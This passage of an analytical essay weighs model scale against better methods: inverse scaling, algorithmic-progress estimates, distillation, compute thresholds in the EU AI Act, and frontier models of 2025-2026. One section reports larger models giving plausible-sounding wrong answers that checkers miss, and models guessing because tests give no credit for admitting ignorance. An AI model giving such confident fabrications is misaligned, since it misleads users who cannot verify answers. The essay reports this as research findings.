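An agent can close some of this gap by checking the small model's work. Suppose a test catches nine mistakes in ten, and the model tries again whenever it fails. Only about 0.5% of steps then end in an unnoticed mistake, and the small model also completes the task about 90% of the time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* argues similarly that a model used in public services needs less ability where its surroundings provide structure and verification. The case for small models in agents is therefore strongest for steps that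 software can check, such as a database query, and weakest for steps that require judgement, such as deciding what to ask the database.

### A tiny model for puzzles

In 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at Samsung, scored higher on ARC-AGI than several well-known language models thousands of times its size. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model is a network with only two layers, and it makes up for its size by using the same parameters many times to revise a rough first answer.

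Large general models have since scored much higher on the same puzzles, so the result no longer shows that small models are the best at them. It still shows that the large models of early 2025 used their size very inefficiently on them. But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained her model on puzzles of this kind, with extra versions made by rotating and recolouring the grids, and it can't do anything else, while the language models it was compared with could also translate a letter or explain a tax form.

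### When larger models do worse

None of these cases shows that a larger model can be worse than a smaller one of the same kind. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and the organisers selected 11 such tasks.

One task required models to change the ending of a well-known saying, for example by finishing "Too many cooks spoil the" with the word "car". People find this easy. A small model may not have learned the proverb well, but a larger one has memorized it so well that it writes "broth". The other tasks exploited similar weaknesses, for example by hiding an easier question inside the real one. Larger models did worse because they were better at something else that interfered with the task.

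Most of these declines did not last. When researchers at Google tried the tasks on a larger model than the contest had used, only four of the 11 still showed a steady decline. On six others, performance fell up to a certain model size and then improved. Developers who see performance on a task fall as models get larger therefore can't assume that an even larger model will do worse.

In a 2024 Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues studied several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. The early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The later and larger ones got more answers right, but they also gave many more wrong answers that sounded sensible, and people who checked the answers often missed the errors. A user who can't verify an answer may be better off with a less capable model that avoids questions it can't answer.

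However, the later models in the study had also gone through more post-training, which can discourage a model from declining to answer. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models guess because most tests give no marks for admitting ignorance. They compared two of the company's small models on factual questions. The older one almost never declined and was wrong about three-quarters of the time. The newer one declined about half the questions, got nearly as many right and made about a third as many errors. This suggests that confident errors depend a good deal on training. Testing whether size also contributes would require comparing models of different sizes with the same post-training.

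### Fixed goals and open-ended work

Small models do best in these studies when someone has defined the task exactly and has data that match it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* recommends that a public agency first define what the task requires, then ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement with a safety margin. If a clinic needs a program that reads handwritten dates correctly 99% of the time, and a small model is right 99.5% of the time, a larger model that is right 99.8% of the time may not be worth paying for.

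The procedure works only if people can state the requirement in advance. In the same week, a lawyer might ask an assistant to summarise a contract, find an error in a spreadsheet and explain a medical report to her father. A small specialist model may exist for each task, but she would need to find it, and developers can't prepare one for a request they didn't expect. Some tasks also combine several skills. A contract dispute over faulty software requires knowledge of both law and programming, and two specialist models may not be able to replace one that knows both.

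A specialist's win on one task also doesn't show which general model is best. Tree-based programs, the puzzle solver and the robot's vision network can't attempt most of the tasks that general language models can. To find out how much size matters for broad work, researchers have to give general models of different sizes the same wide range of tasks, including some that the models' developers did not prepare for.

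## How much of past progress came from scale, and how much from better methods?

Small general-purpose models often beat older ones many times their size. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, emphasizes this in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, does better than Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B does better than BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Dubach (2026) discusses the essay from an investor's point of view in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* and reports that Hooker sees such cases as a systematic trend. She concludes that better techniques have contributed more to recent progress than scale has.

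### New small models and old large ones

Hooker's examples compare models by parameter count. The comparison looks different when it uses training compute, given by the formula 6 × N × D. The token counts (D) come from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
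|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as the Llama model but used only about five times as much compute. The Llama model still performed better, so Meta must have had better methods or better data. This demonstrates an improvement of a factor of five or more, though someone who compared only the parameters would put it at 22.

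BLOOM is an even clearer example, with far more parameters than Llama 3 8B but probably less training compute. According to *BLOOM* (2022), hundreds of researchers built the model together and trained it for three and a half months on a French supercomputer. To match Llama 3 8B's compute, it would have needed about 680 billion training tokens. GPT-3 and Gopher, which were of similar size or larger, trained on about 300 billion, so BLOOM probably trained on fewer than 680 billion.

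The calculation is harder for Aya 23 8B, the model that Hooker compares with BLOOM. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024) notes that Aya 23 8B started from one of Cohere's Command models, and Hooker lists it among the small models that learned from larger ones.

Falcon may also be an easy model to beat. Almazrouei and colleagues trained it with more than 15 times the compute they used for their 40-billion-parameter model, but its average score on their tests was only 70.3, compared with the smaller model's 67.1.

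For the wider trend, Hooker uses data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Hooker had already presented these data in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Over two years, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77%. Meanwhile, a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one.

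The rise in the small models' scores doesn't show how much came from better methods and how much from more compute. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so a Llama 3 model used about eight times as much compute as a Llama 2 model of the same size. The growing number of large models that small ones beat is weaker evidence, because it compares the best small model with every large one, and more of the large ones will be bad as more people submit them.

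Larger models still do better when they are trained the same way. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3 on roughly the same amount of text, and on MMLU-Pro the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 48%, 66% and 73%. Meta's researchers attribute the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more varied data and to greater scale, and say they changed the design very little.

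### How researchers separate compute from methods

Researchers usually separate the effect of scale from that of better methods by comparing how much compute models needed to reach the same performance in different years. Suppose that in 2022 models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP score 40, 50 and 60, and that in 2024 models trained with 10²² and 10²³ FLOP score 50 and 60. Ten times the compute adds ten points, and so do two years of better methods. The compute needed for a given score has fallen tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it usually includes better data as well as better algorithms.

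Real models are less convenient, because newer ones also tend to use more compute, which makes the two influences hard to tell apart.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used a scaling-law formula in which the losses from limited model size and limited training text also shrink over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

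In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Measuring progress over a long period requires this because benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish new models. The team gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, and that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. A computer can then find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. This makes it possible to compare models that share no benchmarks, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met.

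To separate methods from compute, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from families of models that share a recipe but differ in compute, so b should be constant within each family. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That rise offsets a yearly drop in ln(compute) of 0.297/0.168, or about 1.8, so by this estimate the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

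The range around this estimate is very wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because the estimate of k rests on only three families of Llama models. The first two gave slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12. A lower slope means compute helps less, so better methods must have done more to produce the same progress. The first two families therefore imply gains of 5x and 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20x.

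Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, since as far as they knew Meta had not trained the smaller versions on the outputs of the larger ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which may be a reason to drop it. This would raise the smaller models' scores and make additional compute look less useful than it was. If this explains the low slope, the estimates of 4 and 5 are more trustworthy than the one of 20.

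We can use these rates to roughly divide the credit between scale and methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, or about two doublings. An algorithmic gain of 2.7 times a year adds 1.4 doublings, so methods would have contributed 1.4 of 3.4 doublings, or about 41%.

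| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of progress from methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 41% (29% to 57%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 56% (0% to 73%) |

Neither estimate can tell us whether methods or compute contributed more. Both are compatible with an even split.

At these rates, we should expect roughly the gain in Hooker's best example, where Llama 3 8B beats Falcon with a fifth of the compute. Falcon's developers started training it in December 2022, and Meta released Llama 3 8B sixteen months later. In that time, the compute needed for a given performance should have fallen by a factor of between 4 and 11.

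### A study that gives compute most of the credit

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) seem to reach a very different answer in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in their MMLU-Pro scores came from training compute, methods shared across the field, methods specific to one company (the "secret sauce") and features of the individual model. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute.

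To break down progress among the best models, they compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest part of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the latest part. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 30% to 85%, so the odds of a right answer rose about 13-fold. The table converts their results into effects on the odds, with some rounding.

| Source of the change | Effect on the odds |
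|---|---|
| More training compute | multiplied by 18 |
| Methods shared across the field | multiplied by 2 |
| The company's own methods | multiplied by 1.3 |
| Features of the individual model | multiplied by 0.3 |

The last row combines two results. Llama 2 70B did better than the study's formula predicts from its compute, release date and developer, and GPT-4.5 did worse, as if OpenAI had used only about a quarter of the compute. OpenAI may have used its compute inefficiently, or the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute may be too high. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and Mertens and colleagues took theirs from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimates they describe as very uncertain. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the first row would fall from 18 to about 8 and the last would rise from 0.3 to about 0.6, but compute would still have the largest effect. Compute also had the largest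 effect when they left out all the models whose figures came from that website.

The starting point matters more, because Llama 2 70B was not really at the frontier in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a far better model, four months before Llama 2. Between the two models in the table, estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold in nineteen months, whereas at 4.1 times a year it would have grown about tenfold.

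Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared methods were worth a factor of 7.5 in compute over roughly the same period. That is tiny beside 5,000 but almost as large as 10. Their estimate of shared progress, about 3.5 times a year, therefore falls between the other two, and the apparent disagreement is mostly about how much compute grew. (The annual rate is shaky, though. In their results the whole gain occurs between the first and second of three periods, with none between the second and third.)

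Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because the data didn't include the compute these models use while they answer. When they put ten reasoning models back in, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the main source. Ho and colleagues found that progress in the year after September 2024 was slightly faster than the earlier trend. They think the likely reason is the spread of reasoning models, which they count as an improvement in methods.

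Compute explains less of the difference in scores once models outside the frontier are included. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32%, while 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom. Training compute alone is therefore an unreliable way to choose among ordinary models.

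### Methods that depend on scale

These estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at any scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that it is.

Suppose that with an old design the loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, and with a new one it falls as compute to the power 0.06. At some small amount of compute the two are equally good. With 1,000 times that amount, a developer who kept the old design would need about four times as much compute again to match the new one. With a million times that amount, he would need 16 times as much. (To match the new design at C times the starting point, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05) = C^1.2, so the advantage is C^0.2.)

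A researcher who compares large models from different years will then record a 16-fold improvement in methods, even though the new design would have brought almost no gain if nobody had increased the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) compares an older kind of network, the LSTM, with successive versions of the Transformer, and finds that the measured gain depends strongly on the amount of compute and the baseline design. It concludes that growth in compute may explain most of what earlier studies measured as progress in algorithms.

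The Transformer still mattered. Bender and colleagues had observed that older networks gained little from extra parameters, so without a better design the additional compute would have helped much less. When gains depend on both scale and better methods, no percentage can divide the credit between them. We can still ask what would have happened if one of them had stopped, and the argument suggests that methods would not keep improving at the same pace if budgets stayed flat.

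Other methods help small models more than large ones. Near the end of training, Meta's researchers gave Llama 3 models the practice questions that accompany two mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24% on GSM8K, the set of school problems, while the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Such techniques help small models catch up with large ones but don't advance the frontier, which fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that methods matter most for smaller models.

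### Progress per parameter

The fastest estimate comes from *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which measures progress per parameter. A model's "capability density" is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model has. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. The Tsinghua University researchers fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports. At that rate, density grows by a factor of about 12 a year.

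Much of the gap between 12 and the other estimates comes from the choice of unit. Training a small model for longer raises its density even if nobody has improved the method. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives an example of training compute growing while size stays the same: Llama 3 70B trained on about eight times as much text as Llama 2 70B. The resulting improvement counts as progress in efficiency under the density measure, but a good part of it counts as scale under a compute measure.

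The density trend is still useful to someone who wants to run a model on a phone, because the memory a model needs and the computation each answer takes depend on its number of parameters. But the trend doesn't apply to everything a model does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models knew, all released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. If density for factual knowledge had doubled every three and a half months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. They gained about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

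The paper calls this a falsification of the densing law. That seems too strong, since the law describes averages on ordinary benchmarks, and the paper agrees that density has risen on reasoning tests. But the result is among the best evidence that the number of parameters matters in itself. Developers have found ways to make a small model reason better, but apparently no way to make it remember more facts. A small model with a search tool can look facts up, which may be enough for a question about a train timetable. Search helps less when the user doesn't know which fact is relevant, as when a doctor describes symptoms that would remind a colleague of a rare disease.

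### What small models owe to large ones

If a training text reads "she poured the milk into her coffee", ordinary pre-training makes "coffee" more likely and treats every other word as wrong. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model might give "coffee" a probability of 40%, "tea" 30% and "bowl" 10%, and the program adjusts the smaller model towards all of these numbers. The smaller model learns from a single sentence that "tea" would also have been reasonable, which it would otherwise have to work out from many other sentences.

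Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 this way, according to *Multilingual Arbitrage*. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B also learned from the outputs of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters during pre-training, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025). In a looser form of distillation, the large model writes answers or whole documents, and the small one trains on them as ordinary text.

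Hooker counts distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, among the techniques that "compensate" for compute. It lets a company serve a good model cheaply. But the small model's training compute doesn't include the larger model's, so someone comparing small models from different years can credit better methods with gains that came from the larger models' compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

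Leaving out the compute used to train a "teacher" model, which a smaller model learns to imitate, can greatly inflate estimates of the savings from better methods. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. If the original was trained on as little as 1.4 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama 2 was, it alone would have used as much compute as Flan-UL2, and including that compute would eliminate the 50-fold saving.

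Whether to include the cost of training the teacher depends on what we want to know. A company that already has a large model can train dozens of students from it and spread the teacher's cost across them, so its saving is real. But someone who wants to know whether the field could have reached the same point without large models has to count the teacher's full cost. Hooker's examples show that people often don't need to use a large model, but they leave open whether someone had to build one first.

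Finding better methods also takes compute, though a single experiment can require little. Almazrouei and colleagues tested their choices for Falcon on models with 1 or 3 billion parameters, and the larger of these needed about 1/3,500 of the compute used for Falcon 180B. Meta judged new datasets by giving each one a share of the text in the last stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model. Each trial took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the compute used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

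At those prices, a university with a modest cluster could discover a lot. But small experiments can mislead. The mathematics questions that improved Meta's small model did almost nothing for the large one. A researcher who ran a small-scale comparison of the two imaginary designs, with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, would see no advantage in the new one and might abandon it. Someone eventually has to test a method at the scale where people will use it. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use for experiments, so outsiders can't say how far progress in methods would slow if budgets stopped growing. It would probably slow somewhat, and the shares in the earlier table don't account for this.

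### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have used training compute as a sign that a model may be powerful enough to be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has additional duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

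In her 2024 essay, Hooker argued that thresholds based on training compute were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". None of the policies explained why it had chosen its number. Forecasts of which abilities appear at which scale have a poor record, so any number would be hard to justify. Training compute also doesn't account for much of what makes a model capable, such as distillation, access to tools and time to reason before answering. She cites an estimate that such improvements can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

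Llama 3 illustrates her point. The 405-billion-parameter version used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold, while the 70-billion version used about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Yet the smaller model scored 66% on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than the 65% of a GPT-4 version from earlier that year, and outside estimates place GPT-4 above the threshold. Meta also used the larger Llama model to help train the smaller one, which the compute formula leaves out.

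This problem grows quickly at the estimated rates of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by using about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. If it falls by a factor of 6 a year, the developer would need about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that they are only a first filter for choosing which models to test for danger. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, while benchmark results come later and depend on how the test is run. Hooker herself grants that the compute count is the same on any hardware and that cloud companies might be able to check it. The evidence about frontier models also supports the reply, because if the most capable new models nearly always use a great deal of compute, a high threshold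 will catch most of them without affecting small developers.

But a first filter is useful only if it rarely misses dangerous models. Flagging a harmless model takes some of the developer's time for tests, whereas a dangerous model that isn't flagged gets no further scrutiny unless the law provides another way to identify it. The AI Act does, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but someone has to notice the model first.

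Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts itself every year to cover the top 5% to 10% of models on an index of several measures, including compute. An index seems better than compute alone, but a percentile works only for some kinds of danger. It makes sense if the worry is that the most advanced models will have abilities nobody has seen before, because it follows the frontier. But a model with a specific dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, is just as dangerous after a hundred better ones have appeared. It would then drop out of the top tenth, and the regulator would stop checking models like it just as they became cheap enough for anyone to train. For that kind of danger the law needs a fixed standard of capability, and a compute threshold used as a proxy for it would have to fall every year.

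## Were the largest models of 2025 and 2026 the best?

Outsiders can't answer this directly because the leading AI companies seldom publish the size of their best models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from an independent testing firm, says OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count of its September 2026 flagship. OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But the number of GPUs doesn't establish the model's size, because training compute also depends on how fast the chips ran and for how long, and OpenAI could have used that compute for more parameters or more training text.

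Outsiders guess at undisclosed model sizes. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post by Oliver Shrimpton, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 1 to 2 trillion parameters, but gives no source.

Others estimate a model's size from its price, since a larger model costs more to run. GPT-4.5, for example, cost $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks this probably reflects the model's size, and for a gap that wide, this is probably right. Smaller gaps are weak evidence of size, because companies also set prices to compete. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, $8 for input and $40 for output, and each costs 20% less than the model it replaced. Google announced that the price of Gemini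 4 Carbon would double on 1 December 2026, with no change to the model.

Price is a poor guide to a model's size, even among models whose sizes are public. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has a trillion parameters and costs about $0.18 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is one thirty-seventh of the size but costs $0.47.

### The large models that disappointed in 2025

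GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the usual example of a very large model that wasn't worth it. Its pre-training used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, too much for any one cluster of chips, so the engineers spread it over several. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

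GPT-4.5 may have done about as well as would be expected from its compute, even though it looks like a failure of scaling. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* makes this case using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The essay assumes that Meta's methods hardly changed in that short time, and uses the models to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was on that trend or slightly above it.

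The yardstick is probably too lenient, because Meta's smaller models got help from larger ones, which flattens the trend. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted, but their estimate of that compute was very uncertain. We can't tell from this evidence whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend. Either way, OpenAI's competitors had found cheaper ways to get better results.

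Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but it still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. It did so because of post-training, in which developers had learned to train models to reason before they answer.

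In Epoch's rough illustration, if OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, the new methods would give equal performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because it estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

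According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 because experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, good post-training data was scarce, and it faced pressure from competitors. If that is right, GPT-5 beat a larger model that never had the same post-training. This is good evidence that a developer in 2025 could gain more from post-training than from a larger pre-training run, but it doesn't show how the two models would have compared with the same post-training.

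The models with the most training compute in 2025 were often not the best, and GPT-4.5 was not the only example. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. Epoch found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, which would compound to more than fiftyfold over the same period.

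In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, a post from March 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described projects at Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI as failed scaling experiments. Meta's newest model was good but not what Mark Zuckerberg had hoped for, and Musk had conceded that xAI, which had built gigantic models, was "not built right first time around". Marcus thinks researchers should turn to explicit models of the world and to systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

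These cases show that a huge budget doesn't guarantee a leading model. But they weren't controlled experiments, because Marcus had no smaller models, trained in the same way, to compare with the large ones. Most of the founders had also left the company Musk was talking about, so his remark could be about its staff or its software as easily as its belief in scale. Competitors with better results were spending heavily on compute too.

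### The return of large training runs in 2026

Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers could expand post-training cheaply at first because it was a small part of the total. By one estimate, they could multiply it by ten every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training becomes $200 million in eight months, as much as the pre-training in Epoch's example. Any increase after that makes the whole run much more expensive.

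If OpenAI's description of the run is right, its largest training run produced its best model, Astra, which seems to confirm the prediction. But OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research as well as large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so training compute wasn't the only thing that grew.

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that help to separate the effect of pre-training from that of what comes after it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pre-training loss of its models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the best recent models are below 0.8. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

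The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss then started to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

GPT-5.5 reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5, meaning it predicted text about as well, but it benefited from more than a year of further progress in post-training. It led the Intelligence Index, a combined score for many tests, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the leading models in April. This suggests that GPT-4.5's enormous pre-training run had achieved something valuable that OpenAI didn't yet know how to use. GPT-5.5 wasn't necessarily as large, though, since better data or methods could have reached the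 same loss with fewer parameters.

The same problem affects the steep fall in loss during 2026. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Adding more code to the training text could also lower the loss on code without making the model larger.

The flat stretch before 2026 may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens contain 5% more text on average, an equally good model will have a 5% higher loss per token, which would hide some improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, also suspects the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

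Pachocki argues that loss is what matters for new abilities. He writes that OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it started using a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz replies that everything about these models is improving at once, so we don't know how much of the new ability came from the lower loss. Pachocki also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and acknowledges that reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.

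Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using the same text and tokens as OpenAI. If companies published parameter counts and the number of training tokens with these figures, outsiders could see how much of the improvement came from size.

### Anthropic's largest tier

Anthropic sells a class of models above Opus, which used to be its top line. They come in two versions, Fable for general use and Mythos for organisations that pass a security check. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

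Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, did better than Opus 5.5 on almost everything Anthropic tested. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, it scored 69.9% to Opus's 62.3%. It also overtook Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Carbon beat it on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

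Comparing two models from one company gives better evidence than comparing Meta's models with OpenAI's, because models from the same company probably share more data and methods. If Fable is much larger than Opus, its lead is some evidence that size helps. But Anthropic doesn't publish the parameter counts, and Fable 5.2 is also seven weeks newer than Opus 5.5. The names indicate which model Anthropic considers better, though people often take them to indicate size.

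### How quickly do cheaper models catch up?

A large model's lead often doesn't last long. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, and said it came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, another programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Google similarly says that Gemini 4 Neon offers Carbon's quality at a cost per task about a third lower.

These are the companies' own figures, and a half-point gap on one benchmark doesn't show that two models are equally good. Even if they were, that would count against size only if we knew Sol was smaller. Most of Sol's saving comes from its price per token, since OpenAI charges a quarter as much for Sol as for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lower price doesn't prove that a model is smaller.

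We would also have to know how OpenAI trained Sol. If Sol has a tenth of Astra's parameters and OpenAI trained it from scratch with better data and less compute, that would be strong evidence that size had become less important. But if OpenAI distilled Sol from Astra, it still had to build the large model first. We would also need to see how a model of Astra's size performs when OpenAI trains it with Sol's method. If the larger model again did better, Sol's success would be an advance in method that benefits large models too.

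A model's score also depends on how much it reasons. Astra scores 43 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, where it writes about five times as many tokens. A smaller model that reasons at length can therefore beat a larger one that answers quickly, and a comparison that ignores effort settings may wrongly attribute the difference to size.

Open-weight models have also been catching up with closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* looked at the 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, and measured how much earlier a closed model had reached each one's score. The gap was almost ten months for DeepSeek V3, at the end of 2024, and had shrunk to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026.

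The open-weight models were growing too, so this was not a victory for small models. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the shortest gap on record, 2.2 months, has 1.6 trillion. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, and said it was the largest open-weight model in the world, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot also credited two design changes that make better use of compute. The leading open-weight developers evidently still thought more parameters were worth paying for, even as their methods improved.

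Better evidence for small models comes from those that can run on a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that abilities that appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available within a year. A user who can wait that long may never need the largest model. But this compares new small models with old large ones, as Hooker did, and the largest new models may still be better.

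### Size and rank among open-weight models

Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because anyone can count their parameters. The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models. All the scores are on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and knowledge. The comparison doesn't give the number of training tokens, so we can't work out the training compute.

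| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
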